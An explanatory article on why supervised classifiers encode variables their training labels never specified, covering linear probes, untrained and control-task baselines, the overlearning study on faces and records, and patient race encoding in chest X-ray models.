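# Why supervised models encode variables their training labels never asked for

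## What it means for a classifier to encode more than its labels

A supervised classifier is a program that learns to sort inputs into categories from examples people have already sorted. A developer might label photographs with the name of the animal in each, then adjust the program until it gives the right name for most of them and for new photographs too. The names are the labels, and the property they state is the target. Most classifiers of images, speech and text are neural networks, which are chains of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes another list from it, using weights that training adjusts.

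Classifiers often carry information about variables missing from their training labels. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained a small network to classify photographs of faces by gender, then tried to predict each person's race from the network's internal activity. They were right for 62 per cent of faces, compared with 43 per cent for always guessing the most common race. When they trained the network on faces of only one race, the figure stayed between 61 and 62 per cent. They called this overlearning. How surprising it is depends on what "carry" means, and researchers use the word for claims of very different strength.

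### Encoder, representation and probe

A classifier of this kind has two parts. The encoder, which is every layer except the last, turns an input x into a vector h = E(x). The last layer is linear. For each category, it multiplies the numbers in h by a set of weights and sums the results to get a score. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the network assigned to the correct label y. The loss is close to zero when p(y) is close to one, and it grows without limit as p(y) falls towards zero.

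The vector h is the network's representation of the input, and each earlier layer has its own representation. The loss depends only on the final probabilities and the label, so it has no term for a non-target variable, meaning any property of the input that the labels do not specify.

To find out whether a representation carries such a variable, researchers freeze the network and train a second, much simpler classifier on its representations. Alain and Bengio (2016) named this classifier a probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Their linear probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the representation. The network's own last layer has the same form, but the probe has separate weights W and constants b, which the experimenter fits to the variable of interest. They compared the probe to a thermometer because it measures one layer without changing the network.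 A linear probe can only weight and add its inputs, so it has little capacity to compute the variable itself. If it predicts the variable better than a stated baseline, the variable is decodable.

### Variables that the labels do not supply

The encoding of a variable is most puzzling when the network could not have learned that variable from the labels. A variable V is label-orthogonal when it is statistically independent of the label Y in the training data, meaning that P(V = v | Y = y) = P(V = v) for every v and y. The label then gives no information about V. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) created such variables by rendering images of ten shapes in every combination of ten textures and ten colours. They trained networks to name one of the three properties on sets of images in which the other two were uncorrelated with it.

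With natural data, a researcher can instead hold the variable constant. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained a network to classify whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help separate the classes. A nonlinear probe, with a hidden layer, still distinguished past from present in new sentences with 83 per cent accuracy. To the nearest percentage point, this matched the result for a network trained on an equally large sample of mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the network's word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text.

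Many reported cases are weaker than this because the variable often correlates with the label. Cows mostly stand on grass, for example, so encoding grass can help a network recognize cows. *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (2026) divides such variables into those that still help predict the label once the main signal is known and those that correlate with the label only through that signal. Song and Shmatikov reported the correlation for each of their pairs as Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no correlation) to 1 (perfect correlation). It was 0.035 for gender and race, but 0.149 for mortality index and patient age in medical records.

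A variable can also subdivide the label, as species subdivides biological family. Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, trained networks to sort photographs of organisms into 40 families and then probed for the 277 species. The probe identified the correct species for 43 per cent of test images, against 5 per cent for an encoder with random weights. An organism's species determines its family, so features that separate species often help to separate families. The network had also started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With those weights alone the probe reached 46 per cent, so training on families had made it slightly less accurate at identifying species.

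Song and Shmatikov's definition of overlearning excludes attributes that correlate with the labels or are finer or coarser versions of them. However, in one of their own tests, the label is indoor or outdoor and the attribute is the type of scene, which looks like a finer version of the label. Label-orthogonality is also easy to confuse with another technical use of "orthogonal". In *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) apply the word to two variables that each help predict the label and are independent of each other once the label is fixed.

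### Four strengths of claim

"The network encodes V" can mean any of the following.

| Claim | What it asserts | What it takes to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Some function of the representation, however complicated, recovers V better than chance | A decoder of any kind that succeeds, or a proof that the layers lose nothing |
| Linearly decodable | A linear probe recovers V | Probe accuracy above a stated baseline, on inputs that the probe has not seen |
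| Enhanced by training | V is more decodable than in the same architecture with random weights | The same probe on the trained and the untrained network |
| Used | The output changes when V's representation changes and all else stays fixed | An intervention on the representation |

The presence of a property in a classifier's representation is a very weak test of what the classifier has learned. In *i-RevNet*, Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) built an ImageNet classifier out of reversible layers, so that anyone can compute the original picture from the representation at any depth before the final projection onto the classes. It misclassified 24.7 per cent of images, the same share as a standard network of similar depth, although it had 181 million parameters and the standard network had 26 million. A reversible version with 29 million parameters misclassified 26.7 per cent. Every property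 of the picture, down to the colour of a single pixel, is present at each of these layers, whether or not the network has learned anything about it.

Presence also cannot increase with depth. Each layer computes its output only from the previous layer's output, so it can rearrange or lose information about the input but cannot add any. The mutual information between V and the representation, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, therefore stays level or falls. If layer 2 follows layer 1, then I(V; h₂) ≤ I(V; h₁). This is called the data processing inequality.

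The layers of a network can make information easier to read. Alain and Bengio trained linear probes to predict the ImageNet categories at successive points in a trained ResNet-50, a common image network. The probes' error fell from 99 per cent on the raw pixels to 31 per cent at the last block. The pixels already held all the information, but in a form that a linear probe could not use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates this with an intercepted encrypted message. The message contains the enemy's plans in full, but it is worthless to a reader who lacks the computing power to break the encryption, so decrypting it creates usable information. When someone reports that a variable "emerges" in the deep layers of a classifier, the variable has at most become easier to read in this way.

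Training is not always the reason a classifier encodes more than its labels. Layers with random weights also transform their input, and Alain and Bengio found that on handwritten digits, the untrained layers of a small network cut a probe's error from 8 per cent to 2. Hermann and Lampinen decoded colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an older image network. Training generally made properties other than the target less decodable, though still above chance. A researcher who probed only a network trained on shape could correctly report that it encodes colour, but readers would be likely to conclude wrongly that it learned colour from that training.

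Whether the network uses the variable is a separate question. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined networks that count the objects in a picture. In the last layer, probes read the count accurately from the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects, but replacing those parts with activations from another picture no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement flipped the answer, although probes there recovered little. Use is the strongest of the four claims about the network, but it does not imply linear decodability, because a network can depend on a variable in a form that a linear probe misses.

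Most published claims about non-target variables establish only linear decodability. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers in earlier studies were tempted to go from "recoverable" to "used" without a test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internals, lists causal relevance among the conclusions that probing alone cannot support. Some claims do not establish even linear decodability. Song and Shmatikov decoded race with an attack network that had two hidden layers. That is enough for their purpose, since an eavesdropper may use any decoder, but it does not show whether a linear probe would have worked. Barez and colleagues warn that when only a complex probe succeeds, the probe may be computing the variable from other features.

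### Shape and colour

The training objective cannot determine whether a classifier encodes more than its labels, because a network that does can produce the same scores as one that doesn't. Suppose every image shows a red or blue square or triangle, with all four combinations equally common, and the label is the shape. Network A's encoder outputs a single number *s*, which is +1 for a square and −1 for a triangle. Network B's encoder outputs *s* and a second number *c*, which is +1 for red and −1 for blue. In both networks, the last layer scores "square" as 2*s* and "triangle" as −2*s*, and in B the weight on *c* is zero.

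On every image, both networks give the correct shape a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), about 0.982, and have a loss of about 0.018, so no test of their predictions can tell them apart. But a probe for colour is right half the time on A's representation, which is chance, and every time on B's.

Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, proves the general version. For any encoder and last layer, appending any function of the input to the representation and giving it zero weight leaves the predictions unchanged, and therefore the loss, whichever loss is used. The predictions therefore reveal a property of the representation only if every admissible pair of encoder and last layer that yields those predictions shares the property. They can't reveal whether the representation contains colour unless something else, such as a representation too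 narrow to hold an extra number, rules out networks like B. Because the loss neither rewards nor penalises colour, the data, the architecture or the training process must determine whether training produces A or B.

Sevetlidis's paper on Bayes-sufficient representations includes an experiment close to this example, but with networks that had to learn their encoders. Each input was a noisy vector that depended on a sign (plus or minus) and, independently, on a level from one to five. The label was the sign, which was almost perfectly decodable from all the trained networks. A probe for the level, where chance is 20 per cent, scored 20 per cent on a narrow representation and 31 per cent on a wide one, so architecture evidently mattered. But the probe scored 35 per cent on a wide encoder with random weights, so although the level was decodable from the trained wide network, training had not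 made it easier to decode.

In the example, the shape fully determines the label. Sevetlidis also considers uncertain labels, where the sign determines which of two outcomes is more likely and the level sets that outcome's probability, from 55 to 95 per cent. The level is still label-orthogonal, because at every level the two outcomes are equally common overall. But minimising cross-entropy requires the network to output the right probabilities, which depend on the level. The best achievable loss is 0.504 with the level and 0.562 without it. When the networks were trained on the probabilities themselves, the probe's score for the level rose to 48 per cent in the wide representation. A variable that is independent of the label can therefore be useful in combination with another variable, so label-orthogonality alone does not prove that a variable is useless for the training task.

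There are three proposed explanations for why a trained classifier encodes a variable it was not trained to predict. The first is that the variable was already readable in the input or in the untrained network, and training removed only part of it. The second is that the variable helps to predict the label, perhaps indirectly, so a network that predicts well has to recover it. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) gives a formal version of this explanation, in which the best encoder under cross-entropy recovers the hidden variables behind the label, up to a linear mixing. The third is that the variable is a by-product of gradient descent, which can build up weight on features that do not correlate with the label.

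## Checking that the labels did not already carry the variable

A network trained to detect a disease may also encode patients' ages because the disease mostly affects older people, so its labels are partly labels for age. Before probing a network, a researcher therefore needs to check whether the labels correlate with the variable across the training examples. Many networks start from weights already trained on other data, so the researcher also needs to check the labels used in that earlier training.

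### Measuring what a label reveals

Cramér's V measures the association between two sets of categories. It starts from a table that counts the training examples with each combination of label and variable. For each combination, O is the observed count and E is the count one would expect if the label and the variable were independent. Then

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

V = √( χ² / (n(k − 1)) )

where n is the number of examples and k is the number of categories in whichever of the two has fewer. The largest value χ² can take is n(k − 1), which is why V cannot exceed 1.

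V is 1 when the variable with more categories determines the one with fewer. In a collection of portraits, each person has one gender label, so identity determines gender and V is 1 however many people the collection shows. Identity subdivides the gender label, as species subdivides family, so learning identity can help a model predict gender.

A different measure is how well someone could guess the variable from the label alone. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, call this the fundamental leakage of the task. For an attribute S and a label Y, it is Pr[S = Ŝ(Y)], where Ŝ(Y) is the best possible guess at S by someone who sees only Y. To calculate it, take the most common attribute value within each label category and add up the shares of all examples that these make up:

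fundamental leakage = Σ_y max_s P(S = s, Y = y)

A representation that yields the right label must reveal at least this much. (They also prove that, under realistic assumptions, a useful representation reveals more than this about some attribute.)

The two measures can differ widely. Suppose a collection contains equally many photographs of each of 500 people. Without the gender label, a guess at the person's identity is right 0.2 per cent of the time. With the label, guessing any one person of that gender is right 0.4 per cent of the time. V is nevertheless 1, because each person has only one gender label. If a probe identified a third of the faces, the label could not account for its accuracy, but learning identity could still have helped the network predict gender.

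The label can also be finer than the variable. If a network learns to name people and a researcher probes it for gender, the label determines the variable. V is again 1, but the fundamental leakage is 100 per cent, so finding gender in the representation is not surprising.

### The overlearning study

Song and Shmatikov studied what an eavesdropper could learn from a network split between a phone and a server. The phone computes a representation and sends it to the server, so the eavesdropper sees the representation but never the photograph or text. They assumed the eavesdropper can also run the encoder on other examples and has attribute labels for them. In their tests, this auxiliary set was half the size of the training set. They passed it through the encoder and trained an attack network, with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, to predict the attribute from the output of the original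 network's last hidden layer, then measured its accuracy on held-out examples.

They did this with seven datasets. Most of the networks they attacked were small. The two that classified faces by gender had three convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, followed by fully connected layers of 128 and 64 units. The network for medical records had only two hidden layers. They used a standard convolutional text network for tweets and reviews, and a larger network based on AlexNet for scenes and for naming people in photo albums.

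| Dataset | Label | Attribute | Guessing (%) | Attack (%) | Published V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace (faces) | Gender | Race | 42.52 | 62.18 | 0.035 |
| FaceScrub (faces) | Gender | Identity | 1.42 | 33.65 | 0.044 |
| Places365 (scenes) | Indoor or outdoor | Type of scene | 1.37 | 31.03 | 0.052 |
| Twitter | Author's age | Author | 6.93 | 38.46 | 0.134 |
| Yelp (reviews) | Review score | Author | 15.88 | 33.09 | 0.033 |
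| Health (records) | Mortality index above zero | Age range | 16.00 | 32.52 | 0.149 |
| PIPA (photo albums) | Identity | Whether two heads come from one photo | 68.50 | 87.95 | None |

The low values of V appear to confirm that the attributes are unrelated to the labels, as Song and Shmatikov's definition of overlearning requires. On every dataset, the attack still beat guessing, which means always choosing the most common answer. Song and Shmatikov concluded that networks overlearn even in their last, most task-specific layers.

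### Recalculating the correlations

Some of those values cannot be Cramér's V as usually defined. The following calculation uses only the formula and the sizes of Song and Shmatikov's datasets, and is not from their paper.

Identity determines gender in FaceScrub, and the type of scene determines indoor or outdoor in Places365, so V should be 1 for both, but the published values are 0.044 and 0.052. FaceScrub contained 500 people, and 1/√500 is 0.045. Places365 has 365 types of scene, and 1/√365 is 0.052. Dividing χ² by the number of categories in the larger variable would give these values, but the formula uses the smaller variable.

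The Yelp figure supports the same conclusion. With 39,000 reviews by 137 authors, random variation alone would produce a V of about 0.06 even if every author gave high and low scores equally often. The published 0.033 is therefore too low to be an ordinary V, and the same correction raises it to 0.19. For the medical records, V rises from 0.149 to between 0.42 and 0.45, a substantial correlation between age and the mortality index.

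A Twitter author's age group is also a fixed property of the author, so V should again be 1. The mistaken divisor would give 0.115 with three age groups and 0.141 with four, a looser match with the published 0.134. PIPA has no published V, but its labels probably carry some of the attribute, because the same person rarely appears twice in one photo and friends often appear together.

UTKFace is the only dataset whose labels still carry little information about race. Its V rises from 0.035 to at most 0.08, depending on how many race categories the calculation included. Knowing a label with two values can raise the accuracy of the best guess by at most V/2, or four percentage points here. The fundamental leakage is therefore below 47 per cent, while the attack reached 62 per cent accuracy.

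On the other datasets, the attack still recovered information that the labels did not supply. Stadler and colleagues point out that the overlearning study did not consider what the label already reveals, but for FaceScrub and Places365 the label reveals very little, because a two-valued label can only about double a guesser's tiny chance of success. However, the claim that the attribute has nothing to do with the task is wrong. FaceScrub has about 150 photographs per person, so a gender classifier has many chances to benefit from recognizing individuals.

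The accuracies for scenes and identities may also have been measured more leniently than they appear. Places365 had 200 images of each scene, so always guessing the same scene would be right 0.27 per cent of the time. The published baseline of 1.37 per cent is exactly five times that, which suggests that a prediction counted as correct if the right scene was among the top five guesses. The same may be true of FaceScrub, where a baseline of 1.42 per cent would otherwise require more than a thousand photographs of one person.

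### Labels from earlier training

A network can also acquire a variable from the labels used in its earlier training. Developers often start with a network trained on ImageNet, whose labels distinguish a thousand kinds of object. Features that separate those objects may also separate many other things, and can remain after developers retrain the network for a narrower task. In Sevetlidis's test on photographs of organisms, described above, species were slightly easier to decode from the network with only its ImageNet weights than after training on family labels.

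The Places365 and PIPA networks in the overlearning study had convolutional layers pretrained on ImageNet. Much of what a network learns in order to tell beds from boats also helps it tell a bedroom from a harbour. We therefore can't tell from the 31 per cent accuracy on scene types what training on "indoor" and "outdoor" produced. To find out, Song and Shmatikov would have had to run the same attack on the pretrained layers before the new training.

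The gender classifiers don't have this problem, but their accuracy table compares the attack only with guessing, not with the same attack on untrained networks. We therefore can't tell what training added from what random layers would have passed on.

The study's best check was training on faces of only one race. Song and Shmatikov did this four times on UTKFace, using a different race each time, and always tested on White, Black, Asian and Indian faces.

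| Race of all training faces | Accuracy at inferring race (%) |
|---|---|
| White | 61.95 |
| Black | 61.99 |
| Asian | 60.85 |
| Indian | 60.81 |
| All races | 62.18 |

Race did not vary within any of the one-race training sets, so it could not correlate with gender or subdivide it. This rules out the labels as the source far more firmly than a low V does. It also shows that the network's representation can distinguish races even when the network has seen only one in training.

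But we would also expect the five results to be close if race could be decoded from these photographs with almost any weights. Skin tone affects the brightness and colour of much of the image, and a layer that responds to brightness and colour will pass on some of that information. The experiment shows that the gender labels did not supply race, but without an untrained network for comparison, it does not show that learning to classify gender made race more decodable.

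### Patient race in chest X-rays

Medical imaging has more evidence on the same question, with better comparisons. Much of it uses two public collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert from Stanford and MIMIC-CXR from a hospital in Boston. The studies report AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen member of a group higher than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

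In the best-known result, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict race from medical images. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reports AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, although radiologists are not generally thought able to do this. The images therefore contain the information in a form a network can learn to extract. Because race was the training target, these networks are not examples of a classifier encoding more than its labels.

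This varies with the type of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) describes networks trained on ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks predicted age and sex well, but predicted race less accurately and did not generalize well across institutions. The experiments suggest that the networks predicted race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

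In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the chest X-ray study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) tested whether a network trained only on diseases also encodes race. They trained a network on the disease labels in MIMIC-CXR and fitted a linear probe for race to its last hidden layer. The probe's AUC was 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.86 for Black patients and 0.84 for White patients. They concluded that networks are likely to learn unintended cues related to race even when race correlates poorly with the disease.

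Banerjee and colleagues ran the same test on a network trained to recognize individual patients and got AUCs of 0.83 to 0.90. Each patient has one recorded race, so labels that identified patients also separated the races. This result is therefore much weaker evidence of unintended learning than the result for diseases.

The labels cannot explain the disease network's result. Gichoya and colleagues trained models to predict race from the disease labels alone, which amounts to estimating fundamental leakage on the AUC scale. The AUC was between 0.52 and 0.61. On a third dataset, models given age, sex and body size as well as the disease labels reached only about 0.65.

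AUC is useful here because the other measures can miss a correlation when one group is much larger than the rest. In the CheXpert training data used in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023), the label for pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, appears on 41 per cent of scans from White patients, 42 per cent from Asian patients and 33 per cent from Black patients. Cramér's V is only 0.043, because Black patients account for 7 per cent of the scans. The fundamental leakage is no higher than the accuracy of always guessing "White", because that is the best guess with or without the label. A researcher who checked only these two numbers would overlook the eight-point gap between White and Black patients, so the label rates for each group are worth checking as well.

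Glocker and colleagues also supplied the comparisons that were missing from the earlier work. They fitted a race probe to four versions of the same architecture, with these AUCs on CheXpert:

| Training of the frozen layers | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease labels, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease labels, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
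| None (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Training the network on White patients alone made almost no difference to how well a probe could predict race from its features, as in the one-race experiment with faces. But the probe did just as well with the general-purpose features of a network trained only on everyday photographs, which could not have learned anything about race in X-rays. With a randomly weighted network, the probe kept well over half of its advantage over chance.

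The disease network does encode race more readably than an untrained one, with an AUC 0.05 to 0.11 higher. This is probably because training on any large set of images produces features that are useful for many purposes, with the disease labels adding little or nothing specific to race. A network that Glocker and colleagues trained on disease, sex and race together predicted race much better than a probe on a disease network did, with an average AUC about 0.17 higher.

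Later studies have found the same kind of encoding, usually without these comparisons. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) reports that networks trained on eye and skin images also encode patients' demographics. In *From Detection to Mitigation*, Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025) probed a disease network trained on CheXpert and obtained an AUC of 0.77 for race. They took this as confirmation that the network encodes demographic information without being trained to. However, 0.77 is no higher than the ImageNet network's AUC on scans from the same collection. The study's labels also correlate with race, since 18.3 per cent of the scans from Black patients showed an enlarged heart, compared with 11.5 per cent of those from White patients.

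The amount of encoding may also depend on how researchers prepare the data. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) started from ImageNet weights and trained on the diseases in MIMIC-CXR, but their race probe reached an AUC of only 0.639, and 0.623 on CheXpert. They kept one frontal image per patient, randomly rotated and flipped the training images, built a test set with similar numbers of each disease in each racial group, and included Hispanic patients as a fourth group. Any of these choices could have lowered the AUC, so the gap between 0.64 and the 0.80 to 0.86 in the 2021 study cannot be attributed to training alone.

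Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, compared six frozen networks, only one of which had trained on chest X-ray diseases. Linear probes on the six, including a network trained only on ImageNet, distinguished Black from White patients with AUCs between 0.71 and 0.90. The researchers then removed the part of each representation that a linear model could predict from race, and retrained a disease classifier on what was left. The classifier's AUC fell by an average of 0.0015. Removing heart failure the same way lowered it by 0.018, even though heart failure was harder to decode than race.

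An attribute's association with the disease labels predicted these drops much better than its decodability did. Kim and colleagues measured this association with the odds ratio, which is the odds of a disease among patients with the attribute divided by the odds among those without it. The absolute value of its logarithm accounted for about half of the variation in the drops across 24 attributes, ten findings and six networks. The removal method erases only linear information and also removes features that merely correlate with the attribute, so it does not establish that the networks causally use the attribute. But the result gives researchers a practical reason to examine the labels first, since they indicate which decodable variables are most likely to matter to the disease classifier.

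## Probing for the variable and choosing what to compare with

A researcher who has ruled out the labels as the source of a variable still has to measure how well the network encodes it. A probe's accuracy depends on the network, the probe, the amount of data and the choice of test inputs. The same accuracy can be strong evidence or no evidence that the network encodes the variable, depending on what the researcher compares it with.

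### The procedure

First, the researcher chooses which layer of the frozen network to probe. Hermann and Lampinen probed AlexNet at its last convolutional layer and the two fully connected layers that follow. In ResNet-50 they probed just before and just after the step that averages over positions in the image.

Probing many layers and reporting only the best inflates the result, because some layer will score well by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon because it tested many brain regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reproduces the mistake using a language network with random weights. Several of the network's internal measurements correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive.

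The next step is to build a dataset in which the variable is independent of the target. Hermann and Lampinen's Trifeature dataset has 100 images of each combination of shape, texture and colour. Their Navon dataset has 3,250 images of large letters, each made of small copies of another letter, so an H built from small Es has the shape H and the texture E. Independence matters as much in the probe's data as in the network's, because a probe for colour could score well by detecting triangles if most of the red objects were triangles.

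The test inputs should also combine the properties in ways the training inputs do not. Hermann and Lampinen tested the networks themselves this way. They trained each Trifeature network on seven shapes, seven textures and seven colours, and every validation image had at least one non-target property that was new to the network, so a network trained on colour had to recognize red on an unfamiliar shape or texture. A probe needs a similar test, or it may succeed by recognizing particular red triangles. With photographs or recordings of people, the same person should not appear in both the training and test sets.

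The researcher then fits a linear probe by minimising

−(1/n) Σ log p(vᵢ | hᵢ) + λ‖W‖²

where p(vᵢ | hᵢ) is the probability that the probe assigns to the correct value of the variable for input i, and ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The second term is called regularisation. It penalises large weights, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

An unregularised linear probe can fit noise. ResNet-50's final representation has 2,048 numbers, enough for such a probe to fit almost any labelling of 2,000 images perfectly, even a random one. Accuracy on the probe's own training examples is therefore not evidence that the network encodes the variable. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) also found that unregularised probes predicted their variable well but picked out directions the network did not use. Regularised probes mostly avoided this when the researchers chose the penalty by intervening on the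 network.

The researcher should choose the penalty λ without looking at the test inputs. Hermann and Lampinen tried 36 combinations of penalty and learning rate for each probe and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy, so their scores are probably slightly too high.

Finally, the score needs a margin of error. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) give the spread to expect from a probe that has found nothing. Its AUC on new examples averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of

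√( (n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁n₀) )

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of test examples with and without the property. With 50 of each, this is 0.058, so about one worthless probe in twenty will score above 0.59. With 500 of each, the same threshold is 0.53. A weak score on a small sample is also poor evidence that the information is missing, and Hai and Li argue that researchers should report such a test as underpowered. The formula covers only the luck of the test sample. Networks trained on different data or from different random weights also vary, which is why Hermann and Lampinen averaged over five trained networks for each task.

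### What each comparison rules out

| Comparison | What a higher score rules out | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common value | The score only reflects unequal group sizes | Whether the network contributed anything |
| The same probe on the raw input | The variable was already as easy to read in the input | Whether random layers would have done the same |
| The same probe on the untrained network | The architecture alone made the variable readable | Which part of the training was responsible |
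| The same probe with random labels (a control task) | The probe only memorised its examples | Whether training made the variable more readable |

Raw input can be a surprisingly hard baseline to beat. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) generated cartoon scenes with four people and two animals, and probed several networks for the figures' positions. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in position that a probe predicts. Two of the networks were image classifiers:

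| Input to the probe | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B/16 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Raw pixels, shrunk to 32 × 32 | 0.995 | – |

With only the trained scores, it would be easy to conclude that both classifiers had learned where things are. But the pixels gave a better answer than either network, probably because each figure moved within its own fixed lane. Training made position much more readable in DeiT, a transformer, and slightly less readable in ResNet-50. (The ResNet-50 comparison is less secure, because its normalisation layers normally rely on statistics gathered during training, and Kutluozen and colleagues left it out of their overall counts.)

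Untrained networks do well partly because they are wide. Each unit with random weights computes a different function of the input, and with enough units, a probe can combine these functions to approximate almost any smooth variable. Kutluozen and colleagues showed this in a simulation with two hidden variables, where a random network of about 100 units was enough for near-perfect linear decoding.

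The untrained baseline must also be fair. Kutluozen and colleagues first gave every probe the same penalty on large weights, and the probe for position scored 0.88 on a trained DINOv3, a self-supervised image network, and 0.33 on an untrained copy. When they chose the penalty separately for each network, the scores were 0.91 and 0.66. The untrained activations varied much less from image to image, so the probe needed larger weights to read them, which the fixed penalty suppressed. Using the same penalty for both networks had more than doubled the apparent effect of training, from 0.25 to 0.55.

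Probes can score about as well on an untrained network as on a trained one even when training has changed the network. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network trained to design molecules and found that probes on an untrained copy scored within 0.036 of those on the trained network for every chemical property. Only the trained network could design useful molecules, so the probes evidently did not detect what training had changed.

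### Flexible probes and random labels

Held-out data do not fully protect against memorisation, because the same items often appear in both the training and test sets. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) measured how much this matters. Hewitt and Liang probed the language model ELMo for each word's part of speech. They then created a control task by giving each distinct word a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could predict them only by memorising which word had which tag.

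| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control. Replacing the linear probe with the large nonlinear one added 0.1 points of accuracy on real tags and 21.6 points on random ones. The large probe's 97.3 per cent accuracy on real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, since the same probe could learn almost any assignment of tags to words. The linear probe also memorised many of the random tags.

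Selectivity can also change a comparison between networks. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer scored 96.6 per cent, barely above the 96.3 per cent for a version with untrained layers on top of ELMo's word vectors. But selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang explain that the untrained layers leave each word's identity easy to read, so the probe can match the word to its usual part of speech, while a probe on the trained layer has to rely on something else.

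This also shows a weakness of the method, since selectivity depends on how easily a probe can identify individual items as well as on how flexible it is. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe seemed the least selective of those tested, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a representation holds nothing useful for predicting random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unnatural. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but in the control it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation.

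For images, the random labels have to be attached to something that recurs. In Trifeature, a researcher could give each pairing of shape and texture a random label, then test the probe on new images of the same pairings. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two such controls for probes that might exploit a state's position in a chain of reasoning. One gives all states at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. For medical images, shuffling the race labels among patients with the same diagnosis would similarly produce a control that a probe could solve only through the link between race and diagnosis.

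Instead of comparing final accuracies, a researcher can measure how much effort a probe needs to reach them. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) imagine a sender who knows the labels and a receiver who has only the representations. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both fit the same probe to all the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a label predicted with probability 0.9 costs 0.15 bits and one predicted with probability 0.5 costs 1 bit. The total is

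L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability given by the probe fitted to the first i blocks. If the variable is easy to read, the probe predicts well after a few examples and the total is short. A probe that has to memorise needs far more examples, and the total is long even if its final accuracy is high.

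Voita and Titov compared a probe's accuracy with its description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the tags. On ELMo's word vectors, a nonlinear probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones (96.3 against 93.7 per cent), but the random tags had a description length of 302 kilobits and the real ones 173. When they repeated this test with ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, and description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. In a second experiment, accuracy was similar on ELMo's first layer (97.8 per cent) and a randomised version of it (95.7 per cent), but the description length was 50 per cent longer for the randomised layer.

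Hewitt and Liang found that training the probe on fewer sentences could also make it more selective for parts of speech. A small training set can therefore be a useful way to limit the probe, provided that the test set is large, since a high score on a small test set may be luck.

### Shape, texture and colour before and after training

Hermann and Lampinen's results show how much it matters whether a probe is compared with chance or with an untrained network. In an untrained AlexNet, a linear probe on the last convolutional layer identified both the large letter and the small letter in Navon images more than 60 per cent of the time, when chance was 4.3 per cent. In an untrained ResNet-50, accuracy was about 25 per cent. On Trifeature, where chance was 14.3 per cent, colour was the easiest property to decode in both untrained networks, followed by shape and then texture.

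Training made the target more decodable than in the untrained network, unless decoding accuracy was already 100 per cent. The other properties generally became less decodable but stayed above chance.

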